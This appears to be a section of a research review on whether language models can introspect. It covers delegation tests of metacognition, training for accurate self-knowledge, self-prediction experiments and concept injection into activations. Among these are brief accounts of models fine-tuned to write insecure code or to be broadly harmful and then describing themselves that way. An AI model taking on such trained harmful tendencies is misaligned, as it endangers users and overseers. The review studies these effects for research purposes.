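Models can imitate human statements of confidence, so a test that doesn't rely on such statements is useful. Ackerman (2025; presented at ICLR 2026) adapted one in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* from animal research, where an animal can skip a trial if it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate work together to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt first shows 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate got right. The model then either answers each new question or hands it to the teammate. A model that can tell what it knows should keep the questions it would get right and hand over the others.

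Ackerman had already given each model the same questions in an ordinary test, so he could compare its decisions with what it had got right. He used 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The 17 models came from six companies, were released between early 2024 and August 2025, and ranged from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.

A model could do well by handing over anything that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore removed the influence of several visible cues statistically:

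- the topic and the type of answer
- human ratings of difficulty, for the science questions
- the length of the question and the share of characters that aren't letters
- for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

After controlling for these cues, the partial correlation between having been right on the ordinary test and choosing to answer in the game was significantly above zero for many models. Newer models tended to do better, but the highest value for any model on any question set was 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.3 explains about 9% of the variation that the cues don't explain.

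This measure is strict, because a model can be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman also compared the decisions with the entropy of the model's answer on the ordinary test. Entropy is high when the probability is spread evenly over the options and low when one option dominates. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this comparison, which accounts for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Only some of the companies provide the necessary probabilities, and Ackerman calculated this only for multiple-choice questions.

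These decisions could reflect simple competition between tokens, in which a likely answer makes the token for handing over less probable. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, then saw the question again if it chose to answer. The effect was weaker but generally still there.

He calls the ability limited for several reasons. Few models showed it on all four question sets, and visible cues often predicted the decisions at least as well as the model's own earlier results. Some models also handed over more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted handing over did so in the wrong direction, as this one did.

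Some of the shortfall comes from how models act on their confidence. OpenAI's models were almost always too reluctant to hand over questions. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same project, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash handed over too many. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team better than either member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

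Ackerman also asked the models how confident they were. These ratings followed the visible cues more closely than the models' decisions in the game did, and usually followed the entropy less closely. A model's behaviour can therefore be better evidence of what it knows than its stated confidence.

### Training models to say whether they know

Training may make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) ask a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, ask whether it knows the answer, so that it can't reread its answer before judging itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests for such abilities, uses the same setup.

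Counting how often the "yes" or "no" is right would be misleading, since a model that knows most answers can do well by always saying "yes". Park and colleagues instead use a measure from psychology, $d'$:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model says "yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "yes" to questions it gets wrong. The function $z$ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that says "yes" equally often in both cases scores 0, and Park and colleagues treat 2.5 as close to perfect. The two "yes" columns below follow from their published rates.

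| Model | Answers right | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | $d'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B after training | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

When asked whether they knew the answer, the three commercial models, all since succeeded by newer ones, responded "yes" for more than half of the questions they got wrong. Responding "yes" every time would have been correct more often than each model's actual responses.

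Park and colleagues' training method, ESMA, adds random noise to all of a model's weights to produce many slightly different versions. Each version answers the trivia questions and says whether it knows the answers. It earns one point for a correct answer and one for a correct "yes" or "no". Without the point for correct answers, a model could learn to answer everything wrongly and truthfully claim ignorance. The weights then move towards the versions that did best:

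$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the current weights, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to version $i$, $\hat F_i$ is that version's score relative to the others, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Five small models started with $d'$ between 0.04 and 0.64 and ended between 0.89 and 1.02. Better trivia scores don't explain the increase, because the smallest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, went from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell by a point.

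The improvement also carried over to a new format, in which a single prompt asks the question and allows "I don't know" as a reply. Park and colleagues checked whether the model's ordinary answer was right, whether it had said it knew the answer, and whether it attempted an answer in the new format. For Qwen2.5 3B, the share of questions on which all three agreed rose from 29% to 60%. They also report gains on other question sets and in languages other than English.

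Training can also reward the wrong thing. *KnowRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with questions the models had generated as answerable or unanswerable. One of its two evaluations tests whether a model's judgments about such questions are consistent. A model could do well on this test by making the same mistake about itself every time, so the other evaluation, which uses an outside set of questions, is more informative.

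### Does the model only see that a question is hard?

The main rival explanation for all these results is that models judge how hard a question looks. Obscure names and requests for exact dates are difficult for almost every model, so a model could predict many of its own failures without any information about what it knows. The experiment with the preschool student offers a small example, in which a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" fed into the same pathway as the persona's "I don't know". Strengthening that feature made the persona more likely to decline to give the square root of 25, which it would otherwise give. Ackerman's controls account only for the difficulty cues he measured, and he acknowledges that others may remain.

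A better test uses questions that one model can answer and another can't. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, which had the same size and design but were trained on different text. On trivia that only A got right, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On trivia that only B got right, A's average was 41% and B's was 48%. If both models were judging only general difficulty, they should have given higher probabilities to the same group of questions. Instead, each gave higher probabilities to the questions it could answer, but the difference was only 5 percentage points for A and 7 for B.

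Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, applied the same idea to the activations of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's activations before it answered, whether it would get a question right, and trained others to predict this from a different model's activations on the same question. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so one model's chances of success were a good guide to another's.

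When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where the models differed, a model's own activations did better on every factual test. The advantage began around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew with depth, which fits a signal that comes from retrieving facts. There was no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a calculation depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

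This is evidence for a private signal about facts, but a very faint one. In a version of the analysis that added a larger model, the published differences imply that a model's own activations predicted success on the disputed TriviaQA questions with an average AUROC of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers also show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it says "I don't know". Another problem, which Ashuach and colleagues cite from earlier research by Chi and others, is that when a model answers wrongly because it retrieved incorrect knowledge, its activations look the same as when it is right.

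Park and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity by using invented facts. They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, and it then answered about half of the whole set correctly. Its $d'$ on these questions was 0.20, and it rose to 0.65 after they applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. They conclude that the model had learned to consult its new knowledge.

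The result is weaker than it looks. After ESMA, the model's "yes" or "no" was correct for 48.97% of the fictional questions. The model answered 51.09% of them correctly, so saying "no" every time would have scored 48.91%. The figures are so close that the model must have said "no" to nearly everything, and the higher $d'$ appears to rest on a small number of "yes" answers. The result also doesn't fully rule out familiarity, because the lessons had made half of the fictional material familiar. Deleting a single fact, such as Curie's birthplace, would be a stricter test.

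## Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models to see whether each had information about its own knowledge that the other lacked. The same comparison works for anything a model does. Suppose models A and B learn from the same records of A's behaviour, then predict what A will do in new cases. If A does better than B, it probably has privileged access. Anyone can easily check the predictions by running A.

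### Predicting an answer without giving it

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on Llama 3.1 70B and three OpenAI models. One question asked a model what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would have written "Fuji" should reply "u". Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether its business advice would favour wealth. The models had to reply without writing any reasoning first.

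Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own replies about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common one. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. The researchers tested the models on kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples.

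| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage holds in both directions, so it can't come from one model being more capable. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of only 0.8 points over other models.

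The models also became better at predicting how often they would give different answers, although the training examples showed only the most likely one. For example, if a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". Llama's average error on such probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after training on its own behaviour, but only to 21.3 after training on another model's.

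In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fine-tuning data included no questions about the model's own behaviour. On prompts where the model's answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7%. Predictions from a memorised self-description would still have matched the old answers, so the model's predictions depend at least partly on its current weights.

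Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates itself, with some layers working out the answer and later layers extracting the property that the question asks about. This would explain why the method fails for long outputs, since a single pass through the layers can produce "Fuji" but not a whole review. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their own reply.

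Self-training also gave no advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

If the models simulate themselves, they run the embedded prompt through their weights much as they would any other prompt. They would then have privileged access to their own answers without inspecting what the weights contain.

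### Comparing a model with its near-copy

GPT-4o and Llama differ in size, design and training text. One model may predict another badly just because the two are so different, a problem that doesn't arise when a model predicts itself. A better test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those made by an almost identical model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, and they chose a subject where they could measure a model's knowledge directly. For a pair of sentences, $S_1$ grammatical and $S_2$ not, the model's own probabilities show which one it prefers and how strongly:

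$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They then asked the model which sentence was better English, and computed a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of its two possible replies. For every pair of models A and B, including each model paired with itself, they correlated A's $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ with B's $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$. This correlation should rise with the similarity between A and B. If models introspect, it should also be higher than similarity alone predicts when A and B are the same model.

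There was no such boost. A model's replies about grammar predicted its own probabilities about as well as they predicted a near-copy's. Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the sentence pairs used for this analysis, although both usually favoured the grammatical sentence. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result for encyclopedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

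The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Binder and colleagues' models also did poorly until they were trained to predict their own behaviour. The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect this. A model spends most of its training predicting text written by others, so learning how people behave helps it more than learning how it behaves itself. Nothing in that text connects the word "I" to the network making the predictions.

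The objection about similarity still applies to the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama. The changed-behaviour experiment only partly answers it. The old and new versions of GPT-4o were closely related, but the scoring covered only prompts on which they disagreed. An experiment is still needed that trains a near-copy of a model on that model's behaviour and tests whether the original still predicts its own behaviour better. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves and attributes this to their access to their own learned abstractions, but he doesn't think these results show any explicit awareness of how they process information.

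### Describing a tendency learned from examples

It would be more useful for a model to describe a general tendency that its training instilled and nobody wrote down than to predict its own next word, which has little practical use. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, without any description of it, and then asked the models about themselves. Models trained on risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking. Models trained to write unsafe programs could produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure", an example that Song and colleagues quote.

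Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments with open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They asked direct questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" They also trained a model to play a game in which it tries to get someone to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. They then asked the model, for example, for a dictionary definition of the word it was trying to elicit.

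The table shows the percentage of replies that correctly described the trained behaviour.

| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rank-32 adapter in every layer | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| One vector, added to the activations | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

The most revealing result is in the last row, where Bozoukov and colleagues optimised a single vector to make the trained behaviour more likely and found that the model also described that behaviour accurately. A fixed vector can't examine the model's behaviour, but it presumably pushes the whole model towards risk, so that the model both picks the gamble and says "risk" when asked what it prefers. The self-description is then causally linked to what the model learned, but through a shared cause, so the model doesn't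 need to consult its own tendency.

Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may also contribute, because it may already connect unsafe code with people admitting that they write it. There was also little sign of a general ability to describe oneself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and using one for questions about the other gave accurate replies only 10 to 22% of the time.

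Such reports can still be informative. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data known to reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first step than before it or after the reversal. But *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains adapters to draw out such reports, calls models' ability to give them without that training unreliable.

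### Reporting numerical preferences

A model that has become generally "risky" needs only one familiar word to describe itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder task, with preferences that have no name. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions for 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random preference weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. (These are numbers in a formula, separate from the model's own weights.) The character picks the option $o$ with the higher score

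$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,o_i$$

where $w_i$ is the preference weight for attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable.

Suppose, to simplify, that Macbeth weighs only two attributes: ceiling height at −80 and floor area at 40. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −52, and one with 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0, so Macbeth chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling. The models saw 50 such choices per character but never the weights. The weights were random, so a character was as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess which.

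Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and worked out from these which preference weights the models were using. These weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the ones that guided the fine-tuned models' choices. The first row is a control that compares the original models' reports with the fine-tuned models' weights.

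| Stage | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models trained on the correct weights for half of the characters and reported on the other half. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights before this training and 55% after it. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own preferences is about 0.80, which corresponds to about 64% of the variation.

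The extra training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no special preferences. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models' usual preferences probably follow common sense. Another model might predict equally well that most people like large condos.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The models may have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences as a side effect of learning to choose as he would. Still, the result is harder to explain away than the one about risk, because a general shift in one direction couldn't produce five different numbers for each of 100 characters. The information was in the weights, no training text had stated it, and the models could describe a fair part of it.

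### The input-only baseline

In their "reality check" of May 2026, Singh and colleagues asked whether a model could pass some well-known tests of introspection using only the prompt. They re-examined two kinds of experiment, neither of them described above.

The first is called biofeedback, after the technique of showing people readouts of their own heart rate. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) picked a direction in a model's activations and labelled sentences by how far each one moved the activations along it. The model saw some labelled sentences and had to label new ones. Success may not show self-monitoring, even though the labels came from the model's own activations. The sentences described good and bad actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. If the direction happens to separate good actions from bad ones, the model can get the label right from the sentence's meaning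 alone.

Singh and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on the token vectors before the first layer, an input-only baseline with no access to anything the model computes. For labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, this baseline typically matched or beat the models. In another control, they fitted the direction to randomly shuffled labels, so that a sentence's meaning gave no clue to its label. The models' accuracy then fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

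They also tested a version by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) about stored facts. The prompt makes a false claim that conflicts with a fact stored in the model's weights, for example that the capital of France is Rome rather than Paris. The model has to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its own activations represent each answer. Here, the baseline received only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome". The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

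| Method | Llama 3 70B, stored answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, stored answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the most common level | 42 | 57 | 42 | 57 |
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Input-only baseline | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |

The baseline beat the model in all four columns, though by only one point in one of them. Singh and colleagues think simple properties, such as how often a name appears in text, may explain this.

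In the second kind of experiment, researchers plant a concept in a model's activations and ask the model to detect it. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept, for instance by telling it that it is obsessed with apples. Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B could not reliably distinguish the prompt's influence from a planted concept, so models that seem to detect planted concepts may just be sensitive to anything odd.

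An input-only baseline shows that a model could have succeeded without access to its internal states, but not how it actually did. The shuffled labels test this more directly, but they also make the task harder, because the model has to learn an arbitrary direction from examples and might fail for that reason alone. These results remove the support for a claim of self-monitoring without proving that the model doesn't monitor itself.

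The earlier studies fare better because they already included outsiders for comparison. In Binder and colleagues' test, the outsider was a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. In Plunkett and colleagues', it was the original model, which was given the same question but had not learned the preferences. Both outsiders did clearly worse. Singh and colleagues accept that Binder and colleagues found some privileged access, but point out that the models had been trained for the task and may only have simulated their answers.

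### Different kinds of self-prediction

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several abilities. Naphade and colleagues, who distinguish introspection about behaviour from introspection about weights and activations, divide the first into three kinds:

- **Short-term:** predicting a property of the next few words.
- **Long-term:** predicting something that emerges only over a long output, such as the choice a model will make after reasoning about a dilemma.
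- **Inverse:** working out which prompt led to a given output.

The benchmark has tasks for each kind, and models that scored well on one kind often did not score well on another. Success on a single test is therefore poor evidence of a general ability.

Without special training, models on average predicted themselves better than other models predicted them ($p = 0.021$). But the other models hadn't studied the target's behaviour, and the comparison doesn't control for similarity. A model that assumes every model behaves as it does would have the same advantage when predicting itself.

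The result on dilemmas is more interesting, since Binder and colleagues' models had failed on long outputs. GPT-5.2 first gave an immediate choice, expressed as probabilities, and in a separate prompt predicted what it would choose after careful reasoning. The prediction was much closer to its eventual choice than the immediate answer was. Asking for a prediction may just make the model consider the dilemma more carefully. In a related analysis of Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues found that such a request spreads the model's attention more widely over the prompt, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis.

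### Do deciding and reporting share a computation?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for evidence of introspection inside the network. They trained adapters for Qwen3 models on choices by characters like Macbeth, but not on self-reports, and measured the accuracy of both during training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accurate reporting appeared long after the behaviour. At step 1,000, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

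The preferences also seemed to move to earlier layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter layer by layer, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suspect that the preferences must be available early enough for the layers that put things into words to use them. Their results with a 14-billion-parameter model support this idea. The model couldn't report accurately when they trained all 40 layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

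They then tested whether accurate reporters use the same parts of the network for deciding and reporting. For each task, they estimated how much every part of an adapter contributed to the output, which gives two long lists of scores, $s_{\text{decide}}$ and $s_{\text{report}}$. Their measure is the similarity between the lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{decide}}\cdot s_{\text{report}}}{\lVert s_{\text{decide}}\rVert\,\lVert s_{\text{report}}\rVert}$$

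A value of 1 means both tasks rely on the adapter in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Across 32 pairs of models, the average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. To check for a causal link, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

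This comes closer to testing causal dependence than any comparison of answers can, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the measure can't be used to judge a single model. All the accurate reporters in this comparison started from the step-3,000 version and all the inaccurate ones from the step-1,000 version, so the measure could reflect some other difference between those versions. We would also expect shared computation if training had taught one set of preferences that both tasks draw on, with neither monitoring the other.

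### Which findings hold up

Binder and colleagues' result holds for short answers from models trained to predict themselves, but attempts to extend it have had mixed success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after the same training. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given records of their own past behaviour predicted their results on a range of evaluations with an average correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted those models' results from the same records with a correlation of 0.28.

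*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from different families did, even when those models were stronger. The comparison doesn't show whether a closely related model's explanations would have helped as much.

Song and colleagues' negative result still holds for open models without special training, though it covers only knowledge of language in models from early 2025 or before. The biofeedback experiments no longer support the claim that models monitor themselves. Betley and colleagues' finding about what models say has been replicated, but a single vector can produce the same result, so it doesn't require introspection.

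Plunkett and colleagues' finding is the best evidence that a model can describe information in its weights that no text has stated. Atkinson and colleagues reproduced it in models with 31 and 32 billion parameters. It didn't appear in their smaller Qwen models after ordinary training, and those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report preferences opposite to their choices, which nobody has explained. In all these experiments, the prompt named the character and the attributes, and the model only had to supply numbers for the preferences, much as it supplies a birthplace when a prompt names Marie Curie.

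## Noticing a concept planted in the model's activations

Fine-tuning stores Macbeth's preferences in the weights, where they stay. Activations exist only while a model processes a text, and researchers can change them briefly without altering the prompt or the weights. If the model's report then changes, the change in activations must have caused it. This directly tests grounding, one of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection.

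Lindsey's main experiments, first published in 2025, use such changes. His method, concept injection, adds a pattern that represents a concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations. He then asks the model whether it notices anything.

### How to plant a concept

A trial with "bread" has four steps:

1. **Deriving a vector.** The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves roughly what is particular to bread.
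2. **Explaining the experiment.** A new prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. It asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. **Adding the vector.** From just before the question until the end of the reply, a program adds the vector to the activations at the same layer.
4. **Scoring.** The trial succeeds if the reply is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and makes the report before it mentions the concept. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the replies.

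In symbols, $a_c$ is the recorded activation vector for concept $c$, $\bar a$ is the average for the other words, $h$ is the model's activation vector during the trial and $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection:

$$v_c = a_c - \bar a, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v_c$$

The order in the last step is essential because the vector also makes the model more likely to write about bread. A model that has just written "bread" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injected thought. Lindsey counted such trials as failures.

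He tested nine Claude models on 50 words. The most capable, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. None of the nine gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

Success depended heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually missed weaker injections. Stronger ones took over the reply. For example, the vector for "vegetables" made the model say that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

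Planting the concept of bread might also lead the model to say "yes" because that answer lets it go on to talk about bread. Lindsey therefore told the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. The experiment verifies only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly. Opus 4.1 also called one planted thought "overly intense", but the experiment doesn't verify that description, which may be a confabulation.

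### Prefilled answers and deliberate thoughts

In a second experiment, Lindsey tested whether the model would use internal information without being told to. He asked it which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

Planting "bread" in the activations on the earlier sentence made Opus 4.1 more likely to accept the prefilled word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. A vector for some other word had less effect, and planting "bread" after the prefilled answer didn't make the model accept it. So the model was comparing the word with information carried over from before the answer, which could be a fairly simple consistency check. The best layer was just past the middle of the network. The layer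 that had worked for detecting injected thoughts had no effect, which suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control a thought. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for "aquariums". The match was weaker when he told them not to think about aquariums, but often still above the level for unrelated words. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it hardly influenced the text. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. As Lindsey acknowledges, this kind of control may not require introspection, since a prompt that mentions aquariums will put the concept into the activations anyway.

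### Does the model know what the thought is?

To succeed in Lindsey's main experiment, a model must both notice an injection and name its content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two abilities separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, Qwen reported an injection up to 53.9% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one.

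The wrong guesses had little to do with the planted concepts. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things.

Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change one ability without the other. The prompt normally has the model acknowledge the instructions with "Ok." When they replaced "Ok" with the planted word, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. Right guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, compared with about 12.

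They conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content, and that the right name comes later, if at all, because the vector keeps pushing the model towards that word. As evidence, they report that when they stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply, detection hardly changed but the model mentioned the right concept much less often. However, this drop appeared only for injections at layer 50 and beyond. At layers 20 to 40, where detection was highest, stopping the injection did not significantly change how often the model mentioned the right concept, so some trace of the content must have survived from the prompt.

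Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in *Latent Introspection*, found such a trace in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They planted a concept by adding a vector while the model processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector before asking about the concept. Any information about it had to come from the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results from earlier text. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how the cache could carry such information, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

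The model also had to pick the planted concept from a list of nine. Perfect identification would convey $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, and in the best of 24 prompt conditions the model's internal probabilities conveyed 1.66 bits. Going by those probabilities, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never "cats" or "bread". These figures come from layer 62 of 64 because the signal weakens in the last layers.

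Lederman and Mahowald accept that this information persists but doubt that the model uses it to detect anything. A leftover trace of "death" could make "death" the most likely choice on a list. Another test, in Sridharan's *Introspection or entropy* (2026), supports them. Sridharan asked 14 open models about a particular concept after planting either that concept or a very different one. No model leaned significantly more towards "yes" when the planted concept matched the one in the question.

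### How much of the "yes" is a bias?

An injection might also make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey had tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. But this test could miss a bias toward "yes", because a model can become much less confident in "no" without changing its answer.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, therefore measured how far an injection moved Llama 3.1 8B from "no" towards "yes", even when its answer stayed the same. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shift was nearly identical for the question about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, with a correlation of 0.999. Beyond this general shift towards "yes", there was no sign that the model detected the injection.

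Results are less consistent across models. Sridharan found that the difference between the two kinds of question averaged about zero, but individual models showed large differences in both directions. Models tended to shift their answers towards "no" on questions they would normally answer with "yes", so an injection seems to make them less certain in general.

Lederman and Mahowald used more unusual controls. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a thought had been injected into another model as to say that one had been injected into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of its coherent replies to feel that it had hands. But at the better settings it reported injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims, which suggests that it can detect some injections but also has a substantial bias toward making such claims.

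Singh and colleagues suspect that models are sensitive to anything odd, and what remains may be that sensitivity. When the only answers allowed in their tests were an injection or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection even though only the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Singh and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out monitoring, because a model could represent its own state correctly without knowing its cause.

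### The circuit behind a report

Tracing how a model produces its report is another way to settle what it detects. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Gemma 3 27B with 500 concepts. It breaks the feed-forward layers down into features, much as sparse autoencoders do with activations, and finds two groups of features that matter to the report.

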